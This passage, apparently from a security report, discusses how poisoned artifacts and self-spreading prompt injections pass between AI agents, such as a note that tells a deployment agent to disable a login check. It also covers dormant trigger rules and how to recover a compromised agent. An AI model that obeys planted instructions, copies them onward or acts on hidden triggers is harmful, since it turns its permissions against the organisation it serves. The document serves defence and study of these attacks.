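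Cline did a similar comparison after its incident. It downloaded the npm packages published between the flaw's introduction and its disclosure, compared every file with the source code, and found no other unauthorised versions. A company that did this before each release could catch tampering before anyone installed the package. However, many builds aren't reproducible because details such as the time of the build end up in the package, so developers have to remove these differences first.

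Reproducible builds can't detect the running example's altered function. The second builder would start from the same altered source and get the same package.

| Defence | Harmful change in the source | Poisoned build cache | Release with a stolen publishing token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code review | Stops it if the reviewer notices | No effect | No effect |
| Required provenance, Build L2 | No effect | No effect | Stops it |
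| Required provenance, Build L3 | No effect | Stops it | Stops it |
| Comparison with an independent build | No effect | Stops it | Stops it |
| Human approval before release | Stops it if the approver examines the package | Stops it if the approver examines the package | Usually stops it, because nobody expected a release |

To require human approval before release, a company must separate the right to prepare a package from the right to publish it. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) describes one such system, generally available since May 2026. An automated pipeline uploads the finished package to a queue, and nobody can install it until a human maintainer approves it with two-factor authentication, a login that requires a second proof of identity. The project can limit its pipeline to adding packages to the queue. The maintainer can inspect the waiting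 package before deciding (InfoQ, 2026).

The token stolen from Cline would have been much less useful if it could only add packages to the queue. Projects often can't restrict credentials this way. According to Khan's *Clinejection*, Cline's credentials for nightly test versions had the same access as those for its main releases, because of how the three registries involved assign permissions. An attacker who reached the less closely guarded workflow could therefore publish to every user. GitHub expects npm tokens that bypass two-factor authentication to lose the right to publish directly around January 2027.

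Approval before release can become a formality, like the silent approvals at the company that He and colleagues studied. A maintainer who receives several packages a day may check only that a release was due. That check would stop an unexpected release but not a poisoned version that arrives on schedule. Releasing less often would give the maintainer more time to check each package, though urgent fixes would take longer to reach the other teams.

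The approver also needs a computer that the attacker doesn't control, and GitHub advises maintainers to use a trusted device. In the running example, the approver can't safely use the agent's own machine, because an attacker with code-level control of it could show them a clean copy of the library while a different copy was in the queue.

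## Poisoned artifacts read by other agents

The altered library does harm only when another team's program runs it. When another agent reads an artifact, plain text can be enough to do harm, because a model may treat any sentence it reads as an instruction, including one in a status report or a bug description.

Suppose the company adds a second agent, which installs new versions of the library on its production servers. The coding agent has no access to those servers, but after each release it writes a task note listing what changed. An attacker who controls the coding agent can have it add a sentence to the note asking the deployment agent to turn off a login check during the update. A person would probably ask why, but the deployment agent may do it, using permissions the coding agent doesn't have.

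This is the confused deputy problem with two agents. Narrowing the coding agent's role doesn't help, because the harm depends on the permissions of the deployment agent that reads the note. The deployment agent also has little reason to suspect the note, because it never saw the attacker's web page. It may trust the coding agent's note much as Haiku 4.5 seemed to trust its own earlier code in *Bad Memory*.

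The added sentence could also ask the deployment agent to repeat the instruction in its own notes. The text would then be a worm, which makes each system it reaches pass on a copy. Researchers built two early examples in 2024, Morris II and Prompt Infection. Morris II spread between email assistants that stored incoming messages and reused them when drafting new ones. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) reports that in one setup about one in five generated messages compromised a new assistant. Prompt Infection spread through messages that agents sent directly to each other, and *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025) describes its spread as an epidemic pattern.

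### Persistent carriers

*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, 2026) defines a persistent carrier as stored content that can outlast a turn or session and later reach a model or "another authority-bearing interpreter", such as a program that loads settings. The task note is a carrier because the deployment agent's model reads it. A file that only a validator reads isn't a carrier if the validator gives the model only a bounded result, such as "valid" or "invalid".

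Zha and Wang reduce a stored prompt injection to three events, in this order:

tainted write to a carrier → model reads the carrier → high-risk action

Content is "tainted" if an attacker may have influenced it. Zha and Wang conclude that reading can be more dangerous than writing, the reverse of the usual view in security. Their correction is useful but somewhat overstated. As they acknowledge, writing to an auto-loaded file effectively schedules a future read, so it makes sense to control writes to those files.

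### A worm in three agent frameworks

Zha and Wang tested three open-source agent frameworks, which they call A, B and C because the maintainers were still working on fixes. They ran the agents in isolated testbeds, connected them to messaging services such as Slack and Telegram, and gave some agents more permissions than others.

Zha and Wang first used a program to trace which stored files could reach the model. They found 31 carriers: 26 entered the context as part of the user's prompt and five as part of the system prompt. Models obeyed planted text more often when it came through the user's prompt, though the paper gives only the labels "High" and "Lower". If this is right, moving memories out of the system prompt, as Anthropic did in Claude Code, may help less than it seems to.

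The worm used task lists that the harness loads on a schedule so that the agent can work without a new request. An unprivileged account sent one message to an agent, which saved the instructions in its task list. At the next scheduled turn, the harness loaded the list and the agent posted the instructions to a shared channel, where another agent picked them up. Without any human action after the first message, the worm reached three agents in a row in each framework and in a chain that crossed frameworks.

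In a further test, as in the task-note example, an agent that could only use files and messages passed instructions to one that could run shell commands, and the second agent carried out the attacker's actions.

The experiments show that such a worm can work, but not how often. Zha and Wang report 100% compliance with GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash, two older models, without saying how many trials they ran. They say a worm could compromise every reachable agent within minutes if the scheduled turns were frequent, but they publish no timings.

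Ordinary permission settings gave only partial protection in Framework A. Turning off messaging stopped the infection from spreading, and turning off file writing stopped it from persisting, but neither setting did both. Turning off both stopped the worm but also stopped the agent from doing its normal work.

### A defence that tracks tainted content

The proposed defence, RTW-A, labels untrusted content as tainted and passes the label on to whatever the model writes after reading it. The harness then enforces four rules:

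- No agent can change the files that set its identity and core policy.
- A tainted file can't enter the context of an agent that still has high-risk permissions.
- New memories go into a holding area. The harness promotes only those that fit a fixed format and come from an allowed source.
- After a model reads untrusted content that it can't avoid, such as an email, the harness blocks high-risk actions or requires approval for them.

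In the running example, the coding agent's note would be tainted because the agent had read a stranger's web page. The deployment agent could read the note only after losing its ability to deploy, or after something other than the model had checked and approved it.

Zha and Wang prove that no attacker's content can complete the three-event chain under these rules. The proof is short because the rules forbid the steps directly, so its practical value depends on the assumptions that the harness sees every relevant read and action, that labels persist between sessions, and that whoever clears a label does so correctly.

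They tested RTW-A only on Framework A, where it blocked every attack they had demonstrated. They say normal work continued, but report neither task completion rates nor the added delay.

Taint labels would probably disrupt a coding agent's work a great deal. Running shell commands, writing scripts and messaging other agents all count as high-risk, and they make up most of its job. It also reads web pages constantly, so nearly everything it writes would soon be tainted, and its files would carry the label to other agents. The deployment agent's work could be disrupted less, because it wouldn't need to read free text from the other agent if the note contained only a version number and a choice from a fixed list of checks.

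### When spread sustains itself

Whether a copied instruction spreads widely depends on how many new agents each compromised agent compromises before somebody cleans it up:

new compromises per agent = artifacts written × chance that another agent reads each one × chance that the reader passes the instruction on

As an invented example, suppose an agent writes 20 artifacts, another agent has a 10% chance of reading each one, and the reader passes the instruction on 30% of the time. Each compromised agent then compromises 20 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.6 others on average, so each generation tends to be smaller than the last and the spread dies out. With 40 artifacts, the average is 1.2 and the spread tends to grow. Starting from one compromised agent, the tenth generation would contain about six newly compromised agents on average. Even then, an outbreak that starts from one agent would die out by chance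 about two times in three.

The formula assumes that every reader is a different, clean agent, that all agents behave alike and that each artifact has at most one reader. If several agents read the same artifact, the average number of readers per artifact should replace the chance of a read. The number of new compromises also falls as fewer clean agents remain.

| Factor | Defences that reduce it |
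| --- | --- |
| Artifacts written before cleanup | Faster detection, limits on how much an agent can send |
| Chance that another agent reads each one | Separate groups of agents, no automatic loading of shared files |
| Chance that the reader passes the instruction on | Fixed formats, checks on memory writes, more resistant models, RTW-A |

Halving any of the three factors would bring 1.2 back to 0.6, but blocking only the harmful action may reduce none of them. *AgentWorm* (2026), a study of a worm that writes itself into an agent's core configuration file, counts an agent as infected only if the text persists, takes effect at the start of each session and spreads. Matsuoka recounts that filters in that study could stop the harmful command while the agent went on infecting others.

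Testing each type of agent separately can also miss an attack that spreads between types. In a hypothetical example from Matsuoka, each compromised networked agent leads, on average, to 0.75 new compromises among networked agents and 0.40 among more isolated ones. Each compromised isolated agent leads to 0.45 among isolated agents and 0.55 among networked ones. The spread would die out within either group alone, but because compromises also pass between the groups, the number of compromised agents grows by about 9% per generation.

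### Measured spread among simulated assistants

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) measures some of these factors in simulated groups of people who each had an OpenClaw assistant with a private memory. The assistants couldn't contact each other, but their users exchanged reports, code and other files. The attacker planted instructions in a few files at the start.

In groups of 30 assistants, the attack reached 60% to 80% of them with GPT-5.6 Luna and 90% to 100% with GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Assistants infected early each infected 1.3 to 2.1 others on average, and an infection grows when that number is above 1.

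The researchers measured how often clean assistants encountered infected files separately from how often they adopted the contents. In the main tests, a clean assistant that read an infected file adopted the attacker's goal 69% of the time with GPT-5.6 Luna and every time with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. But only 18% to 55% of the files that clean assistants read were infected, depending on the model. Reducing encounters may therefore be more practical than waiting for models that always resist. In the large groups, 53% of infected assistants infected nobody, while the most prolific 20% caused 69% of the infections, so screening the most widely shared files first should be effective.

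These results depend on the attacker's server. Models tend to paraphrase, which damages an instruction a little with every copy, so in the main tests infected assistants sent each new file to the server, which restored the original instructions. A list of approved outside addresses would block that step. The attack also took a lot of preparation, with 4,002 development runs for GPT-5.6 Luna alone. The researchers gave up on Grok 4.6 after 571 runs because of the cost, so that model may still be vulnerable.

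Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) report more reassuring results in *Mind Viruses*, a study of ideas that agents spread by persuading each other. One such idea, that AI should dominate humans, spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. A brief warning in the system prompt gave almost complete immunity. They call the risk real but currently limited.

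The warning may not work as well against other attacks. According to Matsuoka, the most effective written warning in *AgentWorm* only reduced the attack's success rate from 65% to 37%, whereas a sandbox that protected the configuration file stopped the infection entirely. A manifesto about AI supremacy is also blatant, and the models in *Bad Memory* often missed subtler instructions.

### Copied instructions and ordinary malware

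All these attacks need a model to read an instruction and reproduce it. Ordinary malware can also spread through agents' files without a model's help. Mini Shai-Hulud, for example, used its own code to copy hooks into coding agents' settings. Matsuoka distinguishes the two kinds of attack because they need different defences. Warnings and better training don't stop a program like Mini Shai-Hulud, and paraphrasing doesn't weaken it.

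A laboratory worm that Matsuoka describes falls between the two. It used a language model to plan break-ins and copied itself to an average of 20.4 of 33 machines on a deliberately vulnerable network. The model was part of the attack, so the target machines didn't need to run an agent. The relevant defences are patching and separating networks.

### Dormant compromise

A copied instruction can also stay inactive until something triggers it. For example, the note might lead the deployment agent to save a rule in its memory to delete old backups whenever a release note mentions a certain phrase. The agent would work normally until the phrase appeared, and ordinary tests probably wouldn't include it. Meanwhile, the rule could spread to other agents without causing visible harm.

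Matsuoka calls this the "Order 66" scenario, after the command in *Star Wars* that turns an army against its leaders. The hidden rule can be in a model's weights, its memory or the harness's files. It can reach many agents through a shared release, through content planted after release, or from agent to agent. Scanning releases therefore leaves the last two routes open. Denying agents the authority to delete backups prevents that harm however the rule reached them.

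To avoid exaggerating the danger, Matsuoka grades the evidence for each step:

| Level | Evidence |
| --- | --- |
| A | A controlled experiment |
| B | Risky behaviour in a real product or released artifact, without proof of malice or widespread harm |
| C | A confirmed malicious artifact or real compromise |
| D | A claim with no reproducible observation |

Grades for separate steps don't apply to the whole attack. For instance, real cases of malicious packages and poisoned agent settings don't prove that anyone has combined them with a dormant rule and mass deletion. Matsuoka found no public record of the complete attack up to 5 August 2026.

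### Evidence from outside the laboratory

Morris II, *AgentWorm* and the worm by Zha and Wang are all Level A evidence, even though some of them ran on widely used software. A demonstration against Microsoft Copilot for Word comes closer to ordinary use. *A security researcher built a self-spreading worm that hides inside Word docs* (Joos, 2026) reports that Håkon Måløy hid instructions in a document, and that Copilot copied them into new documents based on it. Microsoft confirmed the behaviour in March 2026, but two attempted fixes failed, and Måløy published his findings after 144 days with the flaw still open. The worm spreads only when a person reuses an infected document, and Joos mentions no victims.

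While training its models against attacks, OpenAI found that instructions had emerged that copy themselves into emails and files. Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, dates the disclosure to 25 September and reports no effect outside simulated tool calls. *Share-Borne AI Virus* also cites 506 posts containing prompt injections that appeared within 72 hours on Moltbook, a social network for agents. These posts show that people target agents with injections in public, but not that any agent passed them on.

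The lack of a confirmed outbreak is weak evidence of safety, partly because few researchers have studied the question. Of the 98 sources that Truong-Le and colleagues reviewed, only four were mainly about attacks on groups of agents and how those attacks spread.

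## When a compromised agent can be trusted again

Once the company discovers that a web page took over its coding agent, it has to decide when the agent can go back to work. The attacker may have left something in the agent's files, in its credentials and in what it produced, so recovery requires three separate conditions:

- **Clean state:** no later session will load anything the attacker controls, such as planted text, hooks or changed settings.
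- **Dead credentials:** no credential the attacker could have copied still works.
- **Clean artifacts:** nobody is still using a poisoned artifact.

Suppose the attacker planted a line in the agent's notes, copied the credentials for its machine's role and removed a permission check from the library. Fixing any two of these leaves a problem:

| What the company fixes | What remains |
| --- | --- |
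| Notes and credentials | Other teams' programs run without the permission check |
| Notes and library | The attacker can read the storage bucket until the credentials expire |
| Credentials and library | The next session loads the planted line, and the agent may remove the check again |

Missing one condition can also undo the other two. For example, if the line stays in the notes, the agent may leak its new credentials too.

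Meeting all three conditions only restores the agent to its state before the attack, so the same web page could compromise it again. The company also has to block the route the attacker used or limit what the agent can do after reading an untrusted page.

No operator can be completely sure of meeting the conditions, because each requires that something no longer exists anywhere. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) notes that a rollback's completeness can only be measured over the affected items that someone has found.

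### Disposable sandboxes

An operator uses a disposable sandbox for one task, then deletes it. This seems to solve persistence, because deleting the sandbox also deletes whatever the attacker changed. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends either using disposable sandboxes or regularly rebuilding from a known-good state, for example every week for a virtual machine.

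Deleting the sandbox removes changes that exist only inside it, such as a running program or an edited shell startup file, even if the operator never finds them. If the sandbox is rebuilt weekly, an attacker who arrives at a random time keeps such changes for three and a half days on average.

But most agents need some of their earlier work, so operators store it outside the sandbox and connect it to the next one. An attacker's changes can return the same way:

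| What often survives | How the attacker's changes return |
| --- | --- |
| Mounted workspace | The new sandbox opens the same folder, including any altered instructions or editor tasks |
| Synchronised memory | The harness downloads the planted text from a central store |
| Repository files | The new sandbox copies the altered code and settings from the repository |
| Caches | A later build uses a poisoned file left by an earlier one |
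| Snapshots | Every sandbox that starts from the saved image contains the changes |

NVIDIA warns that a poisoned hook in a repository can affect everyone who clones the repository. Cline's issue-sorting agent ran on a temporary machine, but code running there could still reach the release workflow through a shared cache.

Disposable sandboxes therefore prevent persistence only if the agent carries nothing over between tasks. The coding agent carries over its notes and the repository, so the company would still have to check both. Deleting the sandbox doesn't revoke copied credentials or remove published packages. It may also destroy evidence of what the attacker did, so the company should copy the disk first.

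### Revoking temporary credentials

Temporary credentials can still work after the machine that requested them is deleted. When a program uses them, the cloud service checks the signature, the expiry time and the role's current permissions, but not whether the original machine still exists. If an attacker copies credentials that expire at 16:00 and the company then deletes the machine at 12:00, the copy still works for another four hours.

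Cloud providers let owners end this access early. On AWS, an owner can revoke a role's active sessions. This adds a rule that denies every request made with credentials issued before a chosen time, which also blocks legitimate programs until they get new credentials. On Google Cloud, the owner of a compromised service account can disable it, which cuts off every program that uses it.

The company should disconnect the machine before revoking the sessions. Otherwise, an attacker's program still running on the machine could request new credentials after the revocation.

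Revocation also doesn't undo what the attacker did with the credentials. The attackers in the Nx case used one role to create a more powerful one, and revoking the first role's sessions would not have removed the second. The company must separately replace any passwords a compromised role could read and remove any login the attacker added, like the SSH key in the METR theft. It should then check that the old credentials no longer work. Cline deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one working.

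### A timeline with invented dates

Suppose the agent reads the malicious page on day 1. The company takes a weekly snapshot of the agent's machine on day 3. On day 10, before the next snapshot, the company discovers the compromise and disconnects the machine.

The earliest time the attack could have started determines which backups, keys and versions are suspect. If the logs show that the agent also visited the attacker's site on day −9, the company can't rule out that the attack started then. The last column of the table shows how that date changes what is suspect.

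| Item | If the attack began on day 1 | If it may have begun on day −9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Snapshot from day −11 | Clean | Clean |
| Version 2.3, published on day −8 | Clean | Suspect |
| Database password, removed from the machine on day −6 | Clean | Suspect |
| Snapshot from day −4 | Clean | Suspect |
| Version 2.4, published on day −3 | Clean | Suspect |
| Version 2.5, published on day 2 | Suspect | Suspect |
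| Snapshot from day 3 | Suspect | Suspect |
| Version 2.6, published on day 8 | Suspect | Suspect |
| Package registry token, on the machine throughout | Suspect | Suspect |

Moving the possible start of the compromise back by ten days doubles the number of suspect snapshots, versions and keys. It also makes the newest clean snapshot 21 days old instead of 14, so the company loses another week of the agent's notes.

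Restoring the newest snapshot would bring back the planted line in this case, but the snapshot is still useful as evidence. If the attack began on day 1, comparing the snapshots from day −4 and day 3 would show what changed on the machine that week, though someone would have to separate the attacker's changes from the agent's own.

A key is suspect, whatever its date of issue, if it still works and the agent or its machine could read it at any time between the earliest possible start of the compromise and the disconnection. The role's credentials from day 1 will have expired, but an attacker's program could have kept requesting new ones until day 10.

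For published versions, the suspect period continues after the company disconnects the machine. If a colleague builds version 2.7 on day 11 from the altered source, it will also lack the permission check. Provenance records can show which versions came from that source. Withdrawing those versions from the registry stops new installations, but the other teams still have to replace the copies they installed. If another agent read the release notes, the company also has to check that agent's memory.

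A dormant instruction makes the start of a compromise especially hard to date. The first visible harm indicates when the instruction activated, but the agent may have saved it weeks earlier.

### Full reset or selective cleaning

Selective cleaning keeps the harmless entries in the agent's memory, but somebody has to identify the malicious ones. A full reset avoids that work by wiping the whole memory, so the agent loses everything it has learned. In the running example, it would forget which tests fail even when the code is correct.

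Few researchers have tested either. *Always-On Agents*, a June 2026 survey, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works, and none of the works it coded reported how often recovery succeeded or what it cost. Several later papers do report measurements.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, compared methods on 150 tasks that an agent had failed because of a faulty memory. Their own method uses records of which memories supported each of the agent's claims, plans and actions to trace what depended on the faulty memory. It then deletes that memory, keeps any step with independent support, and repeats the affected steps needed for a correct answer. The main tests used GPT-4o, an older model.

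| Method | Failed tasks corrected | Corrected tasks that failed again | Harmless memories kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wipe the memory | 40.7% | 19.7% | 0% |
| Delete every memory retrieved for the task | 34.0% | 43.1% | 78.9% |
| Ask a model what to repair | 77.3% | 12.1% | 100% |
| Follow the links, repeat only necessary steps | 85.3% | 26.6% | 100% |
| Follow the links, repeat nearly all steps | 84.0% | 7.1% | 100% |

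A task counted as corrected only if the answer contained all the expected facts, and an empty memory often couldn't supply them. The low score for wiping the memory therefore doesn't mean that the harmful content survived, and a full reset may be safe.

The 26.6% figure is also too high as an estimate of the risk from planted text. Only 42 of the 150 tasks involved poisoned memories, and most of the repeated failures came from outdated records. Judging by the published rates, the other kinds of fault, including poisoning, returned in about 9% of corrected tasks. In a separate set of 50 tasks with poisoned memories, the method corrected 68.0%, and 5.9% of those failed again. Repeating nearly all the steps made failures rarer but took about 24 model calls per task, compared with 5.7 for the method.

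Wang and colleagues identified the faulty memories for each method they tested, but a real operator may not know which memories are faulty. Their method also accepts any memory not identified as faulty as valid support. If an attacker planted two matching entries and the operator found only one, the method could therefore count the undetected entry as support for the other. The tests provide little evidence about cleaning up copies, because the method found independent support for 141 of 143 derived memories and quarantined none.

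### Finding the malicious entries

Deletion works well when the operator knows exactly what to delete. In *MemPoison* (2026), more than 90% of poisoned responses at the three reported difficulty levels recovered after the researchers deleted the planted entry and reran the agent's search. This fits the *HarnessSafe* tests, in which the researchers also knew what to remove.

Agents do worse when they have to find the entries themselves. In *MemSecBench*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) poisoned agents' memories, then gave every agent the same neutral repair request, which didn't identify the planted text. On average across 24 combinations of harness, memory system and model, agents removed the malicious content in 86.3% of poisoned cases, but kept all the required harmless memories in only 62.5%. They did both in 56.1%.

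The harness made a large difference. With GPT-5.5 and the A-MEM memory system, agents did both in 93.3% of cases in OpenClaw but 24.0% in Hermes, another harness. Chen and colleagues ran each case once and used a model to judge most of the results, so small differences mean little, but this one is too large to dismiss. A repair procedure that works in one harness may not work in another.

The source of a memory entry may be a better clue than its content to whether it was planted. In *memorywire*, Munirathinam (2026) tested seven ways to clean a memory containing 30 planted entries, scoring each from 0 to 1. Doing nothing and wiping the whole memory both scored 0. Deleting everything from untrusted sources scored 0.64, while detectors that examined the content scored 0.036. Munirathinam designed both the clean-up tool and the benchmark, so the exact scores need independent confirmation. The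 weak result for content detectors does match what Xie and colleagues found with guardrails.

In the running example, the agent wrote the planted line itself, so filtering by source works only if the line's label records that the agent had just read a stranger's page. Munirathinam also found that no automatic method could remove a malicious instruction from a legitimate entry without deleting the entry, so a person has to review such entries.

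Another option is to make suspicious memories less likely to be retrieved. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting is Not Always Bad*, add small random changes to each memory's embedding, measure how the memory responds, and gradually lower the ranking of those that respond unusually. They report that this reduced the success of attacks with hidden triggers by more than 95%. The method assumes that only a small share of memories is malicious. It also leaves the planted text in the store, so it reduces the risk but doesn't fully meet the clean-state condition.

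An agent may have mixed planted text into its summaries, but deleting everything that might depend on that text can erase almost as much as a full reset. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes LinEra, a system that records every source the agent could see when it wrote a memory. When the agent summarised whole sessions, deleting 1% of the conversation turns erased 73.0% of the memories derived from the conversations. When it summarised four turns at a time, the figure was 3.8%. Operators who want to be able to clean memory selectively should therefore have their agents write small summaries from the start.

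**Memory records marked invalid.** Some memory systems mark an old record as invalid but keep it. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) tested whether five such systems then withheld the record from the agent. Two could still return it. Graphiti did so by default, and mem0 did so only with its normal filter turned off. In 699 of 1,620 trials with these two systems (43.1%), agents took the unsafe action that the old record permitted. Telling the model to ignore outdated facts reduced the rate only to 37.2%, but filtering out invalid records before the model saw them reduced it to zero.

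The records in that test were an organisation's own old policies, not an attacker's text. But the same flaw would matter after an attack, because an operator could mark a planted memory invalid and wrongly believe the agent would never see it again. After cleaning the agent's memory, the operator should run ordinary searches and check what the agent receives.

### Rolling memory back to an earlier date

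Rolling back falls between a full reset and selective cleaning. The operator restores the memory as it was before the attack, which requires knowing when the attack began but not which entries are malicious.

*ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) saves a complete snapshot each time an agent's memory changes. The user can choose a version by its identifier or describe the change to undo in plain words. Given a description, the system picked the right version as its first choice in 20.5% of cases on one benchmark and 33.4% on another (the paper's text gives 39.4% for the second). After an attack, the operator should therefore use the logs to choose the version.

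Restoring an old version worked much better than asking the model to ignore what came later. On one set of questions about the earlier state, Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, scored 38.5% after a rollback and 2.8% when the researchers only told it to act as if a rollback had happened. These tests used ordinary updates, not attacks, so they don't show how well rollback removes text planted by an attacker.

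ChronoMem also deletes all later versions when it rolls back. After an attack, the company should copy those versions before rolling back, to preserve evidence and recover legitimate notes.

Products offer more limited features. According to Su and colleagues, Google's Vertex AI can restore an earlier version of a single memory. The rewind feature in Google's Agent Development Kit applies to one session and doesn't restore state shared across a user's sessions or anything outside the system. OpenAI's Agents SDK can remove recent items from a conversation's history. Neither the rewind feature nor the Agents SDK feature would remove a line from the coding agent's notes.

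Rolling back an agent's memory doesn't undo an email, a payment or a published package, and it can cause a second harmful action. *Always-On Agents* describes research showing that an agent restored from a checkpoint may repeat an irreversible action or reuse an approval that was only valid once. For example, a checkpoint from just before a release might contain an approval to publish, and the restored agent could publish again.

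### What NVIDIA's sandboxing guidance makes easier

NVIDIA's security testers consider three controls mandatory for coding agents: blocking network connections except to approved destinations, blocking file writes outside the workspace, and blocking changes to the agent's configuration files, wherever they are stored. NVIDIA bases the list on its testers' experience and gives no measured success rates.

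| Control | Clean state | Dead credentials | Clean artifacts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Restricted network access | Planted text can't fetch new instructions from an unapproved site | An attacker has fewer ways to send credentials out | Little effect, because the agent still has to publish |
| No writes outside the workspace | Shell startup files and installed programs stay unchanged | The attacker can't redirect other tools' traffic to steal data | Little effect on the library |
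| Protected configuration files | Hooks, tool-server settings and instruction files stay unchanged | Little direct effect | The agent can't put a poisoned hook into a shared repository |

These controls have to be in place before an attack, and they also shorten the investigation afterward. If the agent couldn't write outside its workspace, the company doesn't have to search the rest of the machine for its changes. This holds only if the operating system enforced the rule, because a harness can check a command before it runs but can't monitor what the resulting program does, as NVIDIA points out.

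NVIDIA also recommends giving the sandbox only the secrets needed for the current task, ideally through a credential broker. The company would then have fewer keys to replace after day 10. NVIDIA advises against saving a user's approvals, because permission given once for a legitimate change could later let an attacker make a harmful one.

Protecting configuration files conflicts with how the coding agent uses its notes. NVIDIA's list of files to protect includes CLAUDE.md, which gives Claude Code standing instructions. If the agent's notes are in such a file, a strict lock stops it from saving new ones. If they are in an ordinary workspace file that the harness also loads, both the agent and an attacker can write to it. The company could keep its own instructions in the locked file and the agent's notes in a separate one, so only the notes would need cleaning or rolling back.

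The controls help least with ensuring that artifacts are clean. NVIDIA's guidance explicitly excludes the risk from manipulated output and treats it as the user's responsibility. The altered library function is inside the workspace, where the agent is supposed to write, and the package registry is an approved destination. Even with all three controls in place, the company would have to review every version published since the earliest time the attack could have started.
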